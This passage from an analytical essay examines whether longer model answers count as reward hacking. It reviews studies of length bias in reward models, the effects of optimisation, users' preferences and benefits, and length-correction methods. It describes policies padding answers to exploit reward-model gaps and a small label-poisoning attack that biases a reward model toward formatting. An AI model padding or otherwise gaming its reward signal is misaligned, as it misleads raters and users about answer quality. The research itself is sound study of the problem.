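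The method is weaker on WebGPT and Stack, where answers from before and after training overlapped little in length, so few length groups contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore tripled the penalty for departing from the base policy and repeated the analysis, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain that remained at equal length rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of it. Stack's gain depended less on length, partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length allowed in training.

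On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Comparing these figures can't show whether the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference, because a correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply. A reward model that added a thousandth of a point per word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1, yet it would predict that raters choose almost evenly between a 100-word answer and a 150-word one. The correlation of 0.72 does suggest that the reward model had learned little besides length. It predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices, while always picking the longer answer would have predicted 55.7%.

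Two other results from the same paper point more directly to exaggeration. Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one for each training pair. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero. When the model scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was nearly always the longer one. A 55.7% preference for longer answers gives little reason for such confidence, although the differences in length may have been unusually large in the pairs the model got confidently wrong.

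Removing pairs from RLCD until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones only lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model that copied the balanced labels should have shown a larger drop, unless length was correlated with something else that the labels favored.

In another experiment, they discarded the reward model altogether and rewarded the policy for approaching a target length $L$:

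$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The resulting policies beat the base policy about as often as policies trained on a real reward model did (last two rows of the table). In direct comparisons, reported in the paper's first version, the length-only policies beat the standard ones 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD, so the reward model helped somewhat, mainly on Stack.

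Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may favour length themselves. But length can't fully explain their verdicts. When Singhal and colleagues had the base policy write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary base-policy answers. The length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for leaving the base policy rules out easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, so the policy has to learn to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and their win rate fell to 53%.

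The experiment shows that a reward model needed little information to match the apparent benefits of this training. It doesn't show that the raters were wrong to prefer the longer answers, and Singhal and colleagues note that answers of the right length are often more informative and useful.

### What optimisation does to a slight preference

Suppose a reward model copied the WebGPT raters exactly, and consider a long and a short answer that differ in no other way that matters to them. If raters choose the long one 55.7% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score higher by

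$$\ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

Singhal and colleagues set $\beta$, the size of the penalty for leaving the base policy, to 0.04. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.23}{0.04}\right) \approx 300$$

A base policy that wrote the long answer 10% of the time would end up writing it about 97% of the time, and one that started at 50% would end at 99.7%. The short answer nearly disappears even though the raters were close to indifferent and the reward model copied their preference accurately.

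Singhal and colleagues also tried a larger penalty of 0.12. With that penalty, the odds grow by a factor of only about 7, and the base policy's 10% becomes 43%. Their actual WebGPT answers were likewise shorter, averaging 120 tokens with the larger penalty and 230 with the smaller one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues for the finding that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in preference data. One would expect this even if the reward model copied the raters' preference perfectly. In that case, the amplification is harmless by the raters' standard, as it was in the earlier example of a 70% preference.

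The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. It also treats 55.7% as the effect of length alone, although raters may have chosen some of the longer answers for their extra content. Finally, it considers only two possible answers, while a real policy can produce countless answers of many lengths.

The last simplification is easy to relax. Suppose the base policy's answer lengths follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the score rises by $s$ for each extra token. Multiplying the curve by $\exp(s\ell/\beta)$, where $\ell$ is the length, gives another bell curve with the same spread and a new mean of

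$$\mu + \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

So the whole range of answer lengths moves upwards, whereas the two-answer version suggests that all answers become the same length. WebGPT's base policy averaged 100 tokens. If the standard deviation was 40 tokens and the raters' 55.7% came from pairs that differed by 50 tokens (the 40 and the 50 are invented), $s$ is about 0.0046 and the new mean is about 283 tokens. The observed average of 230 could therefore arise without the reward model exaggerating the raters' preference. But the formula assumes that each extra token adds the same amount to the score, however long the answer gets, and nobody has checked that against the raters.

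### Longer versions of the same answer

Detecting exaggeration requires comparing the preferences of reward models and people on the same pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares them for five features, including length and structure (lists and similar formatting).

For length and structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions that people had put to models on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer, changing nothing else, and rewrote the result to be shorter again. The researchers paired the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people recruited through Prolific judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used public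 collection of preference data.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of cases, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. Excluding ties and split votes left 89 pairs, so the human figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference.

The reward models and people usually agreed on structure. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of cases, and people preferred it about equally often. Their verdicts differed on only 12.6% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. A high rate of choosing some feature is evidence of exaggeration only if people choose it less often, so by the raters' standard the problem is the 60.1% rate, not the higher 89.5% rate.

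The structure result also shows why people and reward models have to be compared on the same pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. Comparing that figure with the reward models' 89.5% doesn't show exaggeration, because ordinary answers differ in many other ways, which often outweigh the formatting. When rewriting removed most of those differences, people also preferred structure much more strongly.

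Counting choices can also make an accurate reward model look extreme. If raters slightly preferred the longer answer in every pair, choosing it 55.7% of the time, a perfect reward model would score the longer answer higher in 100% of pairs. Taking the majority of three people reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. The length result is largely unaffected, because the rates at which reward models and people favoured the longer answer are on opposite sides of 50%. Counting alone could produce that difference only if people were almost evenly split on the pairs where the reward models favoured length.

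A better defence of the reward models is that they never learned from the people Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited on Prolific. A reward model exaggerates if it favours length more than the raters behind its training data did, and those raters may have liked padding more than the Prolific participants. The comparison therefore measures how well the reward models predict the preferences of a new group. That matters to companies, which want reward models that work beyond their original raters, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models copy their raters or exaggerate.

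The rewriting also limits what the result shows about length. GPT-4o had instructions to add words and nothing else, so the longer versions contain padding rather than further advice. People who reject a padded answer about sleep may still prefer 600 words to 100 if the extra words cover morning light and when to see a doctor. The raters would then sincerely prefer long answers for what they usually contain. A reward model that learned this as a preference for length itself would score padding highly too, and a policy that responded by padding would be exploiting a real gap between the model's scores and the raters' preferences.

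Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to score this new version below the chosen answer.

| | Change in how often the reward models favour the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 points (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 points (−17.8 to 11.0) |
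| Structure | −10.0 points (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 points (−5.4 to 14.9) |

After the correction, the reward models' disagreement with people about structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had already matched people's preference. The 95% confidence interval includes no change, so the experiment doesn't establish that the correction did harm. But an increase makes sense, because if a reward model already matches people's preference for lists, training that weakens its preference moves it away from theirs.

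The length result is less of a success than the fall of 15 points suggests. The reward models came to favour the longer version about as often as people did, or at least at a much closer rate. But they disagreed with people on nearly as many individual pairs as before, so they were not much better at predicting when people would prefer the longer version.

### How few labels teach a preference

A reward model can also pick up a preference from a very small part of its data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4 rather than by people. They removed every pair in which an answer contained a list or bold text. They then added a few pairs that were identical except for the formatting, always marking the formatted answer as the winner, and tested the trained reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

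| Share of added pairs | Favours the list | Favours bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most about 500. About 100 labels were enough to move the reward model from no preference about lists to a clear preference for them.

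Zhang and colleagues present this as an attack on the reward model, and it does show how easily a few labels can bias one. But it isn't evidence of exaggeration. The added pairs favoured the formatted answer every time, and the rest of the data gave no evidence either way, so a reward model that copied the labels exactly would favour the formatted answer in 100% of the test pairs.

If human raters decide most comparisons on content and only a few are close enough for layout to decide, whoever happened to judge those few pairs can determine which formatting the reward model favors for everyone. Another rater's preference for plain text would never enter the data.

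The 57.5% for bold text in the first row is harder to explain as copying, because no training pair contained bold text. The preference may have come from the language model that the researchers turned into a reward model. But with 200 test pairs, the figure is only just distinguishable from chance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy that already used many lists and much bold text. Both became more common, even with the reward model from the first row, which showed no preference for or against lists in the controlled test. Lists may have been more common in answers that it scored highly for other reasons. Methods that kept scoring the policy's newest answers produced more formatting than a method that scored one fixed batch, although all used the same reward model and the same number of prompts. So the training method can change a policy's style even when the reward model copies the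 raters equally well.

### Newer reward models

Several recent measurements show a much weaker link with length than Singhal and colleagues found. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31.

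Some current reward models err in the other direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five current reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they generated a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model that ignored padding would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one was padded.

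None of the five did so. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length but usually ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one when the correct answer was padded, so it was apparently responding to length. Several newer models ranked the correct answer lower once it was padded, sometimes below a short incorrect one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers.

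No human judgments were collected for comparison with these reward models. Still, few raters who noticed the error would choose a wrong answer because the right one was wordy, so the reward models probably depart from the raters' preferences too. Raters might complain that a policy trained on one of these models gives answers that are too short.

On general prompts, the newer models still score longer answers slightly higher. Fein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between length and score for one leading model, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. When they compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across all five models was 0.10, while the corresponding figures from 2023 were between 0.55 and 0.72. The prompts and answers differ too much for an exact comparison, but the drop is large. Exaggeration is therefore less likely to explain long answers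 from policies trained on recent reward models than from policies trained on 2023 reward models.

Reward models don't always favour a feature more than people do. Before Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models in their experiment, the models chose the more sycophantic version of an answer less often than people did. This result concerns sycophancy rather than length.

Some new tests can't show whether a reward model copies the raters' preference or exaggerates it, because of how their designers chose the pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will do badly on these pairs. But so will a model that perfectly copies voters with a mild preference for length, if nothing else in the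 answers explains why voters chose the shorter ones here. To distinguish the two models, the test would also need pairs in which voters chose the longer answer.

### Lengths that no rater compared

A reward model can copy every recorded choice correctly and still give the wrong scores to the answers that training produces. Suppose raters compared answers about sleep that were 100 to 300 words long, and the reward model's score rose by 0.23 for each extra 100 words, exactly in line with their choices. If the score keeps rising at that rate, a 600-word answer scores 0.69 above a 300-word one, which predicts that raters would choose it two times in three. But the raters never compared answers that long. Perhaps they like detail up to 300 words and then lose patience, and would choose the 600-word answer only 30% of the time.

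More rater choices from the same range of lengths wouldn't reveal this error, because the reward model predicts them correctly. Optimisation makes the error matter because it moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, even at lengths the raters rarely or never saw. In this example, a larger $\beta$ might have kept the answers near 300 words, where the scores were still right.

In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the average answer after training was longer than the average in the preference data, but by different amounts. It had 257 tokens on Stack, compared with 236 in the preference data, 230 compared with 169 on WebGPT, and 94 compared with 45 on RLCD. The RLCD policy's answers were about twice as long, on average, as those its reward model had learned from. The averages don't show how many long answers the data contained, but extrapolation was probably a greater risk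 on RLCD than on Stack.

Their results also allow a rough check on whether the reward models overrated the trained policies' answers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gain of 0.82 on WebGPT predicts that raters would prefer the trained policy's answers to the base policy's about 69% of the time, but the simulated judges preferred them 58% of the time. The predicted rate on Stack is 71% and the observed rate was 58%. On RLCD, the rates are 72% and 63%.

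In all three cases, the reward models predicted larger gains than the judges found. On WebGPT, where nearly all of the gain came from length, the excess in the prediction probably did too. However, the judges were language models rather than the raters, and the predictions would be somewhat lower if the gain varied a lot between prompts. The gap also doesn't show whether a reward model exaggerated the raters' preference from the start or copied it well and then extrapolated badly.

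A company could separate these explanations by showing its raters pairs of answers in two length ranges, the one in the original data and the one its trained policy now produces, and comparing their choices with the reward model's predicted probabilities. If the predictions already favour longer answers more than the raters do in the original range, the reward model exaggerates their preference. If the predictions are wrong only in the new range, the reward model has extrapolated badly. If they match the raters' choices in both ranges, the raters do prefer the 600-word answers, and calling those answers reward hacking requires a standard other than the raters' preference.

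## Whether people who use long answers gain from them

Users' interests could serve as the other standard for defining reward hacking, but only if someone knows whether longer answers help them. Researchers have often measured which answers people choose and what they believe about them, but rarely whether people who read a longer answer understood more, decided better or got more done.

### What users choose

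Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, but Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons in which people judge answers to their own. Registered users of the company's chat application talk to whichever model they like, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison. A user who accepts sees two unlabelled answers to the message they just sent, one from the model they were using and one from another model. They can choose either answer or mark both as good or both as bad, and the conversation continues from the winner.

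By the company's own figures, an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the one it was compared with won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If it makes no difference which side of the screen an answer appears on, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. The win rate rose with the difference in length, so the 500 words separating the 100-word and 600-word answers about sleep would probably matter less.

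The figures don't show how much users liked length itself. The two answers came from different models, and the longer one may have come from the better model. A much shorter answer may have been a refusal or skipped half the question. When a user asked for a story or a report, length was part of the request.

Scale AI's ranking method deals with part of this problem. It estimates each model's strength together with the effects of length, formatting and loading time, and longer answers still did better. But it gives each model only one strength score. If a model's answers vary in how fully they cover a question, the fuller ones will be both longer and better, and the estimated effect of length will include that improvement in quality. Scale AI warns that confounders it did not observe could explain the correlations.

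Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they subconsciously took the wait as a sign of more careful thought. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) supports this idea by comparing answers that appear gradually with stored answers that appear all at once. When the same text appeared all at once, voters were 23 percentage points less likely to tag it as complete and 12 points more likely to tag it as superficial. Long answers take longer to appear, so some of their appeal may come from the wait, which doesn't benefit the reader.

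Even with these doubts, Scale AI's data count against a simple split in which paid raters like long answers and users don't, because the people choosing were users with their own questions. However, they saw two answers side by side, as raters do. They were also an unusual group, with a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree. Prolific's participants, who also chose between models they had talked to, did not favour the wordier model.

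### What readers believe about longer answers

A user might choose a longer answer because it is better or because it looks more trustworthy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested the second possibility by varying the explanation that came with an answer. In the experiments on length, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, from school and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

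The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Those of middle length had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones had 64 to 115. The researchers also varied the stated confidence among "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and spread all nine combinations of length and confidence evenly over the questions.

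People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times more probable if length affected confidence than if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, the chance that a participant had more confidence in the correct one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, where guessing would give 50%. The data were about four times more probable if these two chances were the same than if they differed.

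This experiment measured what participants believed. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, participants were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. These figures combine explanations of all lengths, so they don't show whether a longer explanation made anyone miss a question they would otherwise have answered correctly.

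People's beliefs about an answer are an uncertain guide to whether they benefit from it. In the same data, Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence happened to match the model's actual confidence. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate because they didn't know enough to correct the wrong ones. Worse beliefs might also leave decisions unchanged.

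The "long" explanations were also about as long as the short answer about sleep, or shorter. The experiment shows that people trust 100-word explanations more than nine-word ones, but not that they trust 600-word explanations more than 100-word ones. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions.

### Wrong answers that beat short ones

Misplaced trust matters most when the longer answer is wrong. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct and others had deliberate errors, and they were about 50 or 100 words long. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended errors. For example, an answer with major errors to a question about dealing with stress included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Then 377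 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which come from chess and are higher for answers that win more often.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
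| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the longer answers with major errors 55 Elo points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, which corresponds to winning 69%.

The study measures which answers people chose. Because Wu and Aji knew which answers were wrong, it also shows when those choices went against the reader's interest in accurate advice. Wu and Aji found that crowdworkers rarely checked facts unless an error was obvious, and they expect the general public to behave similarly. The crowdworkers' mistaken choices don't fit the assumption that raters have read carefully and know what they are choosing, but they suggest that many end users would make the same mistakes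 in their own conversations.

Length itself did no harm here, since the errors made the answers bad. The experts were better at catching errors, but when both answers were correct, they still preferred the one with 50 extra words. They favored it by 133 points, compared with 121 for the crowdworkers. The experts judged few comparisons, so the two leads are effectively equal.

Tone can have a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated the answers' overall quality, and the researchers checked a subset for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality, at 0.68.

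The error marks measure what the crowdworkers believed, and the quality ratings are closer to measuring what they would choose, but neither measures whether they benefited. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, though the experiment was not designed to vary length, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. By the researchers' count, they contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. A cautious 100-word answer about sleep could therefore look less reliable than a confident 600-word one even if it was more accurate.

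### Questions that need only a few words

For some prompts, it seems safe to judge extra length useless without asking users. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 such prompts for a test called YapBench. Some are nearly empty messages, such as a row of dots, which call for a brief request to clarify. The rest are factual questions with one short answer and coding requests that a single line satisfies. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient, and counted how many more characters than that each of 76 models used.

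When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only "Jupiter", while several newer models added its diameter, its mass and comparisons with Earth. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, also had the lowest overall excess length, at 23 characters, averaged from its medians for the three types of prompt. GPT-5.2, a much later model, had an excess of 87. Across 57 models with known release dates, excess length rose slightly with time, with a correlation of 0.21. But GPT-5, another later model, had the lowest median excess on factual questions, at 8.5 characters.

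YapBench does not measure choice, belief or benefit. The researchers decided on the ideal answers by internal review, without users, so a high score shows only that a model wrote more than they thought necessary. The extra text can also be quick to read. Eighty-seven characters is about 15 words, or four seconds of reading, and someone curious about Jupiter might enjoy them. But the excess varied by a factor of ten or more, and some models wrote far more than that.

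The sleep question would not qualify for the test because it has no single short answer. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts where detail helps, such as requests for teaching or step-by-step instructions, so that the benchmark doesn't reward answers that are too brief. Until then, a low score on YapBench is no evidence that a model gives the right amount of detail when a user needs a lot.

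### What readers can do afterwards

Measuring benefit requires giving people answers of different lengths and testing how they do afterwards. Few experiments have done this with chatbots. *HARP* (2026), which describes a platform for research on people using AI, includes a design for such an experiment. Participants would work from a product document with an AI assistant whose answers are short, medium or long, and then take tests of recall and comprehension. The researchers would also ask how useful the answers were and how much mental effort they took. They had not begun collecting data when they published the design.

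Records of students using an AI tutor come closer to measuring benefit because they include each student's next message. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), the longest quarter of responses were followed by the lowest rate of apparent understanding and the highest rate of renewed confusion. But the study did not vary response length experimentally, and the tutor may have written more when a student had a harder problem. At a given length, responses that elaborated concretely on the point were associated with better understanding. For the sleep question, this suggests that 600 words explaining one change might help a confused reader more than 600 words listing ten, although the tutoring records can't establish that.

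*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives a more controlled comparison, though it uses simulated conversations with no real people. It compares many conversations with the same model and the same instruction, some in which the model happened to give short replies and others in which it gave long ones. On five of six tasks, results were 10% to 50% better in the conversations with the shortest replies. On the sixth, results were worse with short replies.

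The paper concludes that longer replies are bad for users as well as for models. That is plausible if a user wants a task done, since a failed task is a loss to them, but the researchers inferred the harm to users without observing it. Models might also write more because a conversation has already gone wrong, in which case the longer replies would be a result of the failure and not its cause.

Two experiments measured people's decisions but varied the kind of explanation rather than its length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI's predictions when given persuasive explanations. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, so they were no more accurate on average, and they took longer to decide. If long answers persuade in the same way, readers would spend more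 time without making better decisions.

The other experiment had the opposite result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with several kinds of help from an AI. They were most accurate, and recovered best from errors, when they had explanations from a language model. These explanations worked better than ones written by experts or a statement of how probable the AI's answer was.

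The difference may arise because readers can check each step of a logical argument but have little to check in a persuasive case for a prediction. Advice about sleep falls in between, because readers can't verify a claim about morning light just by thinking about it, but they can try getting morning light for a week.

### People who want the detail

The case for longer answers is strongest when people ask for them. A user who writes "explain in detail" has stated a preference about length, which no rater could know better than the user does, and a 100-word reply would not follow the instruction. Other users imply the same preference by asking for a lesson, a plan or a draft. Criticism of excess length should not cover these cases.

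Patients also seem to find human experts too brief. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the language model's averaged 3.4, so the model's were slightly too long but closer to the ideal. Patients also rated the model's answers as more complete, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for the physicians'. These ratings measure what patients wanted and how they judged the answers, but not how the answers affected their health.

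Medical experts' ratings give less support for longer answers. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, experts rated answers from three chatbots to questions about recovery from back surgery. The chatbots' average answer lengths ranged from 294 to 462 words. Across all the answers, length was unrelated to accuracy or safety, and longer answers were rated slightly lower for quality and even for completeness. The relation between length and quality differed between chatbots, so it may not be general.

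People's preferences can also conflict with safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were consistently longer but tended to be rated lower on the criteria most important for safety. This doesn't show that the extra words made the answers less safe, but it weakens any argument that patients must be better off with long answers because people prefer them.

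Readers may get what they want from a long answer without reading all of it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study in which 11 people asked AI systems health questions, participants more often reported scanning the longer answers for relevant information. When asked about length, they still tended to value the longer, more comprehensive answers. A reader who finds what they need by scanning spends less than the two and a half minutes it takes to read a 600-word answer in full. But someone who scans can miss important information, such as advice to see a doctor.

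### How far the evidence reaches

Of the three readings of users' interests, the one based on what users choose has the most direct evidence. Scale AI's users often chose much longer answers in their own conversations, so under this reading there is little reason to call long answers reward hacking in general. The exceptions are groups like Prolific's participants, whose choices did not favour length, and individual users who wanted short answers.

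The evidence on what informed users would choose is indirect. The experiments on belief show that length and confidence can make people trust an answer more than its accuracy warrants, so some people would probably choose differently if they knew which answers were accurate. Wu and Aji's experts, who were better at spotting errors, are the closest to informed users in these studies. They preferred a longer answer when it was correct but turned against it when it contained major errors. However, they compared 50-word answers with 100-word ones, and they didn't need the advice themselves.

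Almost nothing measures whether longer answers advance users' goals. A company could find out by randomly giving people who ask about sleep a short or a long answer and asking them to record their sleep for two weeks. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

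Here $\delta$ is the difference in average sleep that the company wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of average sleep across people. If the difference is 5 minutes a night and the standard deviation is 40 minutes (both invented figures), each group needs about 1,000 people. That is a large study for a university department but a small one for a company with millions of users.

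## Which standard the methods for correcting length assume

Researchers are already trying to make models less wordy, without waiting for trials of this kind. A length correction is any change to the data, the reward or the evaluation meant to remove the effect of length. It makes sense only if length should count for less than it does, which depends on the reference standard. Papers that propose corrections rarely name their standard, but readers can usually infer it from how the papers test for success.

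### A reward model that sets length aside

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, call verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice: answers grow longer and look more detailed or better formatted, but "the actual quality does not improve". They attribute this largely to human raters' preference for longer answers. Accurately learning a preference that raters really hold is not hacking by the raters' standard, so "actual quality" must be judged by some other standard.

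ODIN is a reward model with two outputs, or heads, which share the same underlying language model. One gives a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training fits the sum of the two to the raters' choices with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. It also minimises

$$\left|\mathrm{Corr}(r_Q, \ell)\right| - \mathrm{Corr}(r_L, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer. This drives the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and pushes the length score's correlation towards one. A further penalty keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. Chen and colleagues then discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

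Discarding the length head is harmless only if length and true quality are uncorrelated. Suppose true quality, as the reference standard defines it, has a correlation of $c$ with length over the answers in the data. A score uncorrelated with length can then have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ with true quality. This limit is 1 when $c$ is zero and about 0.87 when $c$ is 0.5. If the reference standard is the end users' interests, $c$ could easily be above zero, because an answer about sleep with six useful tips is usually longer than one with two.

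The correction brought no improvement by the raters' standard. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of pairs in the test data, which came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. ODIN's quality score had almost no correlation with length (−0.03, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary reward model), but it predicted slightly fewer of the raters' choices (69.2%, compared with 70.1%). It was more accurate than the ordinary model when raters had chosen the shorter answer (45.4% versus 39.3%) and less accurate when they had chosen the longer one (82.4% versus 86.8%).

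Chen and colleagues use the policies they trained with ODIN as evidence. They treat average answer length as a measure of hacking, and compare policies by how well GPT-4 rates their answers at each length. ODIN's policies did better than the others at 210 tokens and above. Eight college students then compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers from policies trained with a length penalty, at average lengths of about 230, 245 and 260 tokens. They preferred ODIN's, most clearly at 260. Their instructions were to consider the user's intent, clarity and precision, directness and relevance, and "Efficiency and Brevity".

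The standard behind this evaluation is the designers' intent. The students were raters too, but they applied criteria the researchers had chosen, including brevity. The researchers also judged for themselves what length was suitable. Because the base policy had learned from good demonstrations and its answers averaged 220 tokens, they suspected that answers under 210 tokens were poor.

Matching the lengths made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that the students never judged whether a longer answer was worse, such as one of 260 tokens rather than 230. Their choices support the claim that ODIN produces better answers at a given length, which is an improvement by any of the standards, but not the claim that verbosity is reward hacking. Chen and colleagues also expect less verbose models to improve users' experience, but they didn't measure whether they do.

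### Comparing answers as if they had the same length

Other corrections change how people evaluate the model rather than the model itself. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each one, and a version of GPT-4 judges which answer is better. Its creators at first left length uncorrected because they had found that people had biases similar to the judge's. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise a model's score by making it wordy. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the baseline model, which beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

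They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. To estimate it, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to baseline $b$'s on instruction $x$. The $\theta$ terms measure the general strength of each model, and the last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than the other. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh levels off, so an answer gains little from becoming still longer once it is much longer than the other. To correct the win rate, Dubois and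 colleagues set the length difference to zero and average over the instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

In an invented example, a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, $\phi$ is 1, and the other terms add up to −0.2. The judge prefers the model's answers 64% of the time. Without the length term, this win rate falls to 45%, so the model loses to the baseline. In the test with the baseline's own answers, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

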